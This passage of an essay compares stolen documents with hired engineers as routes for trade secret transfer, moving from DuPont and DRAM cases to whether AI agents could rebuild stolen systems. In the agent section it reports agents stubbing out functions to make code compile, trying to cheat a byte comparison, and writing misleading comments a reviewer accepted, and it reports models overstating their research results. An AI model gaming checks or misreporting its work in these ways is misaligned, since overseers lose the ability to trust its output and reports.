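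Investigators found DuPont documents in the possession of both Liew and Maegerle. The documents included technical blueprints, according to Seyfarth's *When Is the Possession of International Trade Secrets a Mistake*. A jury convicted the two men and Liew's company in 2014, and the judge sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison. The Pangang group paid more than $20 million for the secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty*.

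Pangang bought the documents and the consultants' help together, so we cannot tell from the price how much it would have paid for either alone. The consultants' help was clearly important, though, because Liew's customers wanted a factory, and somebody had to turn drawings of DuPont's plants into a design for a different site and answer questions about it. Maegerle had retired in 1991, more than 15 years before some of this work, but his knowledge was still worth buying because pigment factories change slowly. By contrast, an engineer who left Google that long ago would have learned nothing there about TPUs, which did not exist yet.

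Liew's lawyers asked the judge for a specific jury instruction on the general skill and knowledge that former employees are free to use. The judge declined, and the appeal court upheld most of the convictions, according to Midpage's *United States v. Walter Liew*. The line between skill and secrets is hard to apply to someone like Maegerle, who had 35 years' experience at DuPont. The documents made the prosecution's job much simpler. If he had brought only his memory, a jury would have had to decide which of his advice came from DuPont's secrets and which any experienced engineer could have given.

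### Radios and X-ray tubes

The case of Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Hytera had struggled to develop digital radios that could compete with Motorola's. It then hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files before leaving the company, and launched radios that the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* calls "functionally indistinguishable" from Motorola's. A jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the trial judge later reduced to $543.7 million.

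The transfer evidently made a large difference, but the files and the engineers arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The source code alone could explain the close match, since two radios running nearly the same program will behave alike. Engineers relying on memory would probably have built a good radio with its own peculiarities. The engineers may have contributed more to the speed, because they knew which of the thousands of files to use and could adapt them to Hytera's hardware. Hytera also already made radios, and according to the absorptive-capacity view, recipients that are already nearly capable should benefit most.

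In 2017 Philips was preparing to close a plant in Aurora, Illinois, where engineers designed and made X-ray tubes for CT scanners. GuoLi, a company near Shanghai that already made X-ray tubes and other vacuum products, helped set up a rival tube-development company in Aurora. GuoLi hired three of the plant's engineers for the new company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Indictment in Chicago Charges Two Chinese Companies and Four Individuals*.

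One of them, Chih-Yee Jen, copied Philips' designs from its databases and used them at the new company. A jury convicted him on 21 August 2026. His two colleagues had already pleaded guilty to possessing stolen trade secrets, according to Peoples Gazette's *Philips engineer convicted for stealing trade secrets for Chinese competitor Kunshan GuoLi* (2026). The court has not arraigned GuoLi or its vice-president, so the charges against them remain allegations.

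Jen's old job suggests why GuoLi wanted him as well as the drawings. Philips Medical Systems' *Second Amended Complaint* (2020), part of a separate civil suit, describes him as having worked on simulation, prototypes, testing, supplier approval and the development of manufacturing processes. The person who approved the suppliers knows which of them could make a part well, which can't be learned from a drawing of the part's dimensions.

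GuoLi could probably have hired these engineers legally, because Philips was about to let them go. Philips paid another departing manager about $54,000 in severance and a bonus of about $34,000 in return for his promise to keep its secrets and not recruit its staff for a year. The complaint alleges that he was already recruiting them eight days before he signed.

Jen took a serious risk by copying the files, and he stood to gain very little from them if experienced people carry nearly all the know-how. His choice suggests that documents are still useful to an experienced engineer, since nobody remembers every dimension and tolerance of an X-ray tube. He may also simply have wanted to work faster or to impress his new employer.

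The theft is better established than what GuoLi made with the designs. In January 2023 a judge ordered two Chinese companies to stop making and selling products that used Philips' secrets (Berg (2023), in *Philips Stops Chinese Rivals From Using Stolen Trade Secrets*). A permanent injunction followed in July, after the defendants failed to hire new lawyers (Bloomberg Law (2023), in *Philips Medical Wins Injunction, Fees in X-Ray Trade Secret Suit*), so no civil trial tested Philips' claims. In 2025 the court froze the defendants' assets for breaching an injunction (Speight (2025), in *Philips wins unprecedented trade secret sanctions against Chinese defendants*).

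*Industrial espionage* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+, reports that GuoLi still makes X-ray tubes from the stolen data and sells them in China, but gives no source. The claim is plausible, since GuoLi made X-ray tubes anyway. It is harder to know how good the tubes are, or how much worse they would be without Philips' designs.

### Memory chips

DRAM, the working memory of a computer, is a good test case for stolen process knowledge because all the main producers make similar chips and compete on cost and yield. Making a DRAM chip takes hundreds of steps, which can be written down, but engineers have to adjust them to their own machines.

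In 2016 the Taiwanese chip maker UMC, which mainly made other kinds of chip, agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese company. UMC hired the head of Taiwan operations at the American company Micron, followed by two of Micron's engineers there, one of whom had downloaded more than 900 confidential files. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, admitting that one of these engineers had used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules, which limit how small and how close together the parts of a chip can be.

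The Micron case is one of the few that show what the file and the engineer each contributed. The file contained the numbers Micron had settled on after long trial and error, and the engineer knew what they were for and how UMC's rules differed from them.

Jinhua never benefited much. In October 2018 the US government stopped American companies from supplying it, and the equipment makers' engineers left the factory before it reached full production. The machines already in place were of limited use without the people who installed and tuned them, and those people didn't need to know any of Micron's secrets to do that work. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft after a trial without a jury.

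ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another Chinese company founded in 2016, has done far better. It started with a large collection of lawfully obtained documents. CXMT said in 2019 that it had obtained about ten million files from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Those files must have been useful, but Qimonda's newest process was about a decade old, and CXMT wanted to make much smaller circuits.

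According to South Korean prosecutors, CXMT got newer knowledge from Samsung. On 22 April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon to seven years in prison. He was one of ten people indicted in 2025 (Reuters, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). Jeon had gone to work for CXMT himself, and he was charged with leaking Samsung's DRAM process during the move, together with a former Samsung executive named Kim (Lee, *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, 2026).

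The information consisted of more than 600 detailed manufacturing steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. Prosecutors alleged that a Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of steps into a notebook by hand, which would not have triggered a download alert. If so, a valuable part of Samsung's process was short enough to write out by hand, as Aschenbrenner supposed AI methods are.

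CXMT apparently did not think the list of steps was enough. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* reports that CXMT allegedly paid Jeon 2.9 billion won (about $2 million), including stock options, over six years. A buyer who wanted only the list would have had little reason to keep paying him that long. Prosecutors indicted three more former Samsung employees in October 2025, and *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* reports that all three now hold key research posts at CXMT.

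Kim's case has taken longer. In February 2025 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for leaking an earlier DRAM process, with circuits of about 18 nanometres. An appeal court cut this to six years that July because he had cooperated with prosecutors (Financial News, 2025). South Korea's Supreme Court then sent the case back because the lower courts had treated separate crimes as one. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court convicted him again and fined him 200 million won, according to the Miami Herald.

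CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. In November 2025 it presented DDR5 chips, the current standard for computers and servers, that were nearly as fast as those of its Korean competitors, though its factories still cannot make circuits as small. DIGITIMES reports that Kim's leak allegedly let CXMT develop its products faster. Prosecutors estimated that the leak of the technology in the October 2025 indictment cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone.

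By that estimate, the leak contributed a great deal, but CXMT also had the Qimonda files, years of state funding, foreign machines that Jinhua could no longer buy, and thousands of engineers of its own. East Germany also had stolen chip designs, but it had no practitioners from Toshiba and no open access to equipment. CXMT's success is good evidence that a well-funded company with documents, experienced hires and equipment can nearly catch up in about ten years, but it cannot show which of these CXMT could have done without.

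Engineers sometimes take files to help them get a new job. In August 2026 a South Korean appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of SK hynix, another DRAM maker, who stole technical data to help him move to a subsidiary of Huawei (Baek (2026), in *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets*). In such cases, the files may do more to help the engineer get hired than to help the new employer.

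### Waymo and Uber

The first large case of this kind in AI concerned self-driving cars. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, downloaded about 14,000 files. He left the next month and founded a start-up, Otto, which Uber bought in August 2016 for a reported $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, after a supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked much like Waymo's.

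Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, four days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information, but said it did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber. In 2019 Uber told investors that an independent expert had made findings against some of its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign the software or pay a license fee.

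Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The file was a weekly progress report with the project's goals, measurements, and notes on technical problems, including some the team had already solved. Much of it was therefore negative know-how, and Levandowski was better placed than almost anyone to understand it.

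Uber employed Levandowski and may have obtained the files through him, but it never ran a commercial driverless taxi service of its own, and it sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. This is only weak evidence against the idea that one outstanding practitioner with good documents is enough, because Uber dismissed Levandowski in May 2017, nine months after it bought his company, and stopped testing for months in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

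### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI, which had offered him a job. A month later it also sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two of the eight of stealing source code while they were already talking to an OpenAI recruiter.

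Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because nothing in it pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again with more detail about Li, and on 15 June she dismissed the suit for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

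Judge Lin's reasoning matters for know-how that nobody has written down. xAI had complained that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects. Lin considered this a routine part of hiring and wrote that any other view could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). The litigator Sarah Tishler had similarly said of the February ruling that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one" (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*).

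An American company that wants a competitor's unwritten know-how can usually get much of it by hiring the competitor's engineers, as long as nobody brings files or asks for specific secrets. Hiring is harder for a foreign company, because engineers may not want to move abroad or may need a permit. The foreign company therefore has more reason to steal files, even if it would rather have the people.

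xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Within hours OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Days earlier Apple had filed a trade secrets suit of its own against OpenAI. None of these disputes has yet produced evidence about whether stolen code from one AI company helped another to train a better model.

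### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of trying to record conversations in a meeting room. On 30 September the company had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use it, and that a camera installed later filmed him checking behind the television. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying it had no sign that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data.

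Alfozan has not been convicted of anything. In October a judge refused to release him, after prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers said he had booked the family's flights more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi*, 2026). He was later freed on a $1 million bond, and in early December prosecutors asked a judge to revoke it. His lawyer says he is obeying the conditions of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

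If the charge is true, somebody thought OpenAI's meetings contained useful information that was not in its files, or not in files Alfozan could open. That belief is reasonable, because engineers in a meeting explain why an experiment failed, which results they distrust and what they intend to try next, and they may write down only the decision. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and a recording can capture some of it for an outsider.

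A recording of a meeting would still be a poor substitute for a practitioner. Engineers leave out what everyone in the room already knows, and a listener cannot ask them to explain it, whereas the laser-builders could ask by telephone. A recording would be most useful to someone who already worked on similar models, and it would help more with a single new idea, like those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had in mind, than with running a cluster.

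Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, which covered only weights, source code and customer data. But the allegations make the case a less clear example of someone who wanted conversations instead of documents.

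### What high pay shows

In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That is about $62.5 million a year, nearly 190 times the roughly $330,000 a year that CXMT allegedly paid Jeon.

The pay is hard to explain if everything a researcher knows is in files that colleagues or competitors could read. But it does not show that the knowledge in these people's heads is worth far more than any document, because Meta was also paying for ideas they had not had yet. The company may also have wanted to keep them away from competitors or to persuade others to join.

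Large computing budgets can justify high pay even for researchers who have no secret knowledge. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing. A researcher whose judgement makes that spending 0.4 percent more productive saves the company $80 million a year, more than the $62.5 million salary. The same judgement would be worth $4,000 a year to a company with a computing budget of $1 million.

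Engineers' pay also cannot be compared directly with the price of documents, because hiring is legal and theft is not. No reputable company can bid for Google's TPU designs. The nearest legal prices cover technology and people together. In July 2025, for example, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made a programming tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of his team. The licence alone would presumably have cost less, but neither company has published separate prices.

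Four months later Google released Antigravity, a programming tool built by a team that included the Windsurf recruits. They had built something similar before, had a right to use the old technology, and had Google's models and computers. This speed is similar to that in the fastest column of the invented example, in which a team has both files and practitioners.

Meta's new team had no such licence. Meta assembled it in mid-2025, largely from people who had worked at OpenAI, Google and other competitors, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users. The team released its first model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, in April 2026. The model did well on many tests, though Meta acknowledged that it was weaker at programming and long tasks. The team's speed in building a competitive model suggests that practitioners can move a great deal of know-how without their old employers' files.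 But they joined a company that already had enormous clusters, plenty of data and thousands of AI engineers, and they would have achieved much less at Zhisuan.

### Limits on where engineers may go

Governments also act as if people carry know-how that files do not. In 2025 newspapers reported that China had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In 2026 they reported that China had stopped the founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country.

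In Taiwan, people who work on sensitive technology with government funding need permission to travel to mainland China, and since 2021 the government has told recruitment companies not to advertise chip jobs there. A 2022 law made it a national security offence to steal the most important technologies for use abroad. Taiwan first applied the law to chips in a case that did not involve China. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at the chip maker TSMC, to ten years in prison for passing secrets about TSMC's newest process to his next employer, the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron. IO+ reports that the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July.

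South Korea leaves more to companies. Under a 2022 law, a company with strategically important technology can name certain employees as specialists and agree with them on limits to working for foreign competitors. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for information about their travel abroad.

These rules are weaker evidence than they look. A travel ban stops an engineer from carrying a laptop abroad as well as from giving advice in person, so a government that cared only about files might impose one too. A ban also wouldn't stop an engineer from giving advice by telephone. Governments could also be wrong about how much one engineer knows, as the Stasi may have been wrong about documents.

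If a company in California shows or describes controlled chip technology to an employee from another country, American export law treats this as exporting the technology to that country, and the company may need a licence. In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they brought no American technology. Many stopped work almost at once. The rule makes sense only if experienced people can help a factory that already has its machines and manuals.

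The rule about sharing technology inside the United States does not apply to permanent residents. Alfozan has been one since 2020, so OpenAI would not have needed a licence to explain its technology to him.

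## Whether AI agents can do the work of the missing engineers

Governments wrote their rules on travel and export licences for human engineers, but a company with stolen files might now use AI agents instead. An agent is an AI program that carries out a long task by itself, reading files, writing and running code, and correcting what fails. Agents can read thousands of pages, explain code that is new to everyone at the company, and adapt it to different hardware. If they can also work out what the files leave out, the company may not need a practitioner.

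Reading the documents is the easy part of the work for AI agents. Ding's 14,000 pages would come to about ten million tokens if a page averages 700 tokens. In one software project in May 2026, agents took in about 600 times as much text in 11 days.

Language models can also make up for some inexperience. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a 2026 study, 24 experts and 24 novices tried to work out how unfamiliar programs worked, consulting a language model 1,517 times in total. This help narrowed the gap in skill between novices and experts, though the study also found harms. If the same is true of chip specifications, a firm like Zhisuan could now get some of the absorptive capacity it lacked by paying for access to a language model.

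### Moving a program to a new language

The May project was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. But the code is public, and at least one other company already runs its service on the new version.

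The agents recovered some knowledge that was only implicit in the old code. Zig programmers have to remember when the program has finished with each piece of memory, while Rust requires them to write much of this into the code. Agents traced how Bun used every field in its data structures and recorded the results in a table for other agents to follow. A new employee would have had to ask a colleague or do the same tracing by hand.

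But Sumner supplied a good deal of know-how himself. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old program should look in the new one. He also watched for mistakes. When he told the agents to make all the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He added a rule for the agents that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within hours. Someone who had never worked on Bun might also have noticed the empty functions, but probably later.

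After the code compiled, the agents ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The finished version passed every test, yet Sumner later counted 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one of them, an agent had left a temporary number in the code that stores long file names, which cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The tests never reached the new limit, but some users' projects did.

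GitHub's rewrite took longer, and users could try the new code along the way. The company moved the program behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). The Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub drove most of the work, with a team behind him. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says the result was 800,000 lines, and he thinks a rewrite of that size would have been unaffordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by his accounting, it took about $120,000 in AI spending and three weeks of his own time. He thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

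Engineer's Codex argues that agents are good at rewrites because the existing application "acts as a specification". Agents can run the old and new programs and compare their behaviour. But the article also warns that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. This is a serious gap for a thief, because much of what a practitioner would have known is that hidden behaviour.

### Rebuilding a game without its source code

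Game companies normally sell the finished program and keep the source code private. Hobbyists recreate the code by decompiling the program, or working backwards from the machine's instructions to code a person can read and change. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that a moderately sized game used to take several active volunteers years. In October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its administrator, known as Encounter, wrote that AI speeds up decompilation significantly if people guide it and review the code. Encounter also complained about opportunists who used AI to rush out ports that barely worked.

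Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news, and AI mostly finished the last part, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. The agents also have an unusually good way to test their work. An agent writes some code, compiles it with the original tools, and compares the result with the game. If every byte is identical, the code is right. An agent can repeat this for hours without anyone checking its work.

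*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that lacked the test. The developer used three agents to rebuild an old first-person shooter and a fourth to review their code. After a month they had decompiled about 80 percent of the game, and it started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had misjudged data types, invented some logic, and removed other logic they judged unnecessary. They had also turned simple memory reads into table lookups that took far longer.

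The reviewing agent missed much of this because the other agents had left comments explaining why they departed from the original, and it accepted those explanations instead of checking them against the game. Heumann concluded that he had never properly defined "correct".

Heumann then added an automatic comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the comparison. Three months into the project, they had recreated 99 percent of the game's functions, and 83 percent matched the original byte for byte. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions and $200,000 or more without them.

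His agents had the original game throughout. In the first month they lacked only a quick way to compare their code with it, and they still went badly wrong while appearing to make steady progress. Agents that rebuilt Google's scheduler from design documents could go wrong in the same way. Their scheduler might start jobs on 64 chips and look finished, but contain invented logic that nobody would notice until a large job failed.

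Rebuilding a system that nobody knows takes a lot of work, even with the finished program. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes an experiment by software consultants on an old business system for which only the compiled programs remained, with no source code or experts. They estimated that the complete job would take six months and up to 20 people. The client chose another supplier, so the consultants never found out whether their method worked on the whole system.

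### What a thief could use as a check

A thief with Google's design files but no running cluster would lack the working original that made these projects quick. Renting TPUs from Google could partly make up for this. The thief could run the same calculation on a rented TPU and on a simulation of the copied chip, and have agents look for differences. This would work best for software and the chip's logic.

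| Part being copied | What agents could compare it with | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logic | The same calculations on a rented TPU | Heat, power use and factory yield |
| Compiler | The results and speed of a model on rented TPUs | Why Google's version is faster |
| Network | Traffic speeds between rented TPUs | Rare faults and worn parts |
| Scheduler | Google's own tests, if the thief took them | Whatever the tests do not cover |
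| Training on the finished cluster | Ai2's published half-trained models | Faults that appear only in larger jobs |

Agents therefore make a company's tests much more worth stealing. Sumner could reuse Bun's tests because they were written in a different language from the program. Someone who stole a complete set of code and tests could use his method without employing any of the original engineers. The charges against Ding mention neither complete code nor tests.

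Public tests can sometimes take the place of private ones. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a language model translate Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming agent whose code is public, from Rust to Python. They used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to decide what to improve next. The original had 648,000 lines and the translation had 41,000. Python programs are usually shorter than Rust ones, but that probably doesn't explain a sixteenfold difference. A benchmark measures only whether the program completes the tasks, so a translation can score well without the parts that the tasks never use. Those missing parts may not matter to a thief if the rest of the program does what the thief needs.

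An agent can also write its own tests. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started with an empty folder and wrote a kernel, the core of an operating system, with a layout like Microsoft's. It ran the kernel in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and all the self-tests passed. This is impressive because low-level code is hard to debug. But self-tests check only for problems their writer thought of, and passing them does not make the kernel a substitute for Windows. Chip designers similarly test their designs in simulators, and agents could presumably do much of that work from a stolen specification. The simulator would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself or a problem at the factory.

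According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, three engineers started from an empty repository and directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The agents built a whole product without an original to copy, which weakens the idea that they can only copy. However, the engineers could decide what the product should do and change their minds when something proved difficult. A thief has little freedom to do this, because the thief's cluster has to train large models at a tolerable speed.

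Agents cannot speed up the machines they are testing, either. Suppose a team needs 200 attempts to find everything its files omit, and each attempt takes a day of engineering and a day of running the cluster. The work would take 400 days. If agents cut the engineering to an hour per attempt, it would still take 208 days. If each attempt required running the cluster for a week, agents would reduce the total only from 1,600 days to 1,408.

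Agents would save more if they analysed each failure well enough to reduce the number of attempts. That is plausible for a fault like Upstage's slow start, which engineers understood only after they put several systems' measurements on one timeline. An agent with access to all the logs could build that timeline in minutes. It would help less with a fault that doesn't show up in the logs, such as a chip that makes arithmetic errors without reporting them.

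### Work without an answer to compare

Part of a missing engineer's work is deciding what to try next and whether a result is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on this kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test was whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the paper describing that method, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

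OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a particular problem for a team with no practitioner to correct them.

This test differs from theft because a thief with the paper would not have to invent the method. The result may even make stolen methods more attractive, since a company whose agents write code quickly but rarely produce good new ideas has a strong reason to steal ideas. Two newer models in the test already had some knowledge of the human method, so they were closer to a thief's position. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their knowledge of the method may have been vague, so an agent with the complete paper might have succeeded.

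Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that the six models tested could not yet replace the staff.

Graphics and articles have little to do with building a cluster, so the result is weak evidence about what a thief's agents could do. But as with some of a practitioner's work, somebody has to judge them because no program can mark them right or wrong. Heumann's reviewing agent judged badly when it accepted the other agents' excuses.

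On the Bun project, agents did nearly all the engineering, while Sumner decided how they should work and whether the result was good enough. If work on a cluster can be divided the same way, a thief may need only a few people with good judgement, and they would not have to come from the company whose files were stolen.

More computing power may not improve the agents' judgement. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a test of agents on open-ended research, concludes that computing power was not the bottleneck. It also warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone, and gets a fuller picture by having reviewers examine the code and results behind each paper. A rival using agents to build a cluster would similarly want someone to inspect the machines as well as read the agent's report.

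All these tests used general models with little preparation for the task, and such models are improving quickly. The results are therefore unlikely to be a good guide to what agents can do in two years. The capable team in the invented example needed more than two years to build a cluster from files alone, so a thief might reasonably start work now and expect better agents by the time bring-up begins.

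### New records to steal

Agents also change what a thief can steal. When agents write most of a company's code, an engineer who once would have fixed a fault without explaining it to anyone has to tell an agent what is wrong and what to do about it. If the company keeps the text of that conversation, a thief can copy it. OpenAI kept a file of instructions for its agents in the same repository as the code they wrote, so a thief who copied the repository would get both.

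Sumner, for example, knew how Bun's code worked, and his three-hour discussion with Claude turned part of that knowledge into a written guide, which soon appeared on Hacker News, a public discussion site. Before agents, he would have had little reason to write such a document, because he could have translated the code himself or answered his colleagues' questions. Heumann likewise spent much of his first month improving the written instructions for his agents, and had a program remind them every hour to reread the instructions. His agents also messaged each other in a shared channel and kept a list of unfinished work. An outsider with those records could follow the project almost day by day.

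Agent transcripts could be especially rich in negative know-how, the knowledge of what doesn't work, because they automatically record each failed attempt, the error and the next attempt. A thief could learn which settings caused a crash, and avoid them, even if no engineer had documented the problem. This should reduce the amount of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but have not.

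Agents on the Bun project produced 690 million tokens of text, roughly a million pages, or seventy times what Ding took. Nobody could read that much, which would once have protected the text, but a thief's own agents could search it for every mention of a particular error.

A thief might not learn much from the agents' transcripts. A company may delete them or store them separately from its code, and the explanations in them can be false, as the comments written by Heumann's agents were. People also still choose the goals and judge the results, often without recording why. Sumner decided to merge the new version of Bun after all the tests had passed and he had tried some commands himself. The project's record would show when he merged it and which tests came before, but not what would have made him hesitate. He later published his reasons, but most engineers don't.

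The transcripts could therefore give a thief most of the ordinary knowledge but little of the judgement. They would still be much more useful than design documents to someone trying to operate a cluster. A month of conversations between operators and their agents would include what broke, what the operators checked first, and which alarms they told the agents to ignore.

### Experience for rent

A thief might also get engineering experience from a rented AI model instead of stealing it. When Claude Fable 5 planned its kernel, it used the structure of Microsoft's, which specialists know well from years of books, articles and leaked details. Anyone who rented the model could benefit from that knowledge. Models have probably also learned a great deal about running Nvidia chips, because so many people have written about the difficulties of doing so. They have probably learned much less about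 the inside of Google's optical switches.

That could change if AI companies train models on their own engineers' work. A model trained on years of Google's repair records might give any paying customer useful advice about a TPU cluster, which would make part of Google's organizational routine available to outsiders. Google would have a good reason to keep such a model to itself, or to remove the records from the training data before selling access. Whether Google or any other company takes either precaution is not public.

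A thief who rented an American company's model would have to show that company Google's files, and the company might notice. The thief could also lose access without warning. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the technology writer Gergely Orosz recalls that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, Fable was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls.

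A rival in China could instead use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. Nobody could then cut off the rival's access or see what the model was reading. The model would be weaker, though perhaps not by much. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.
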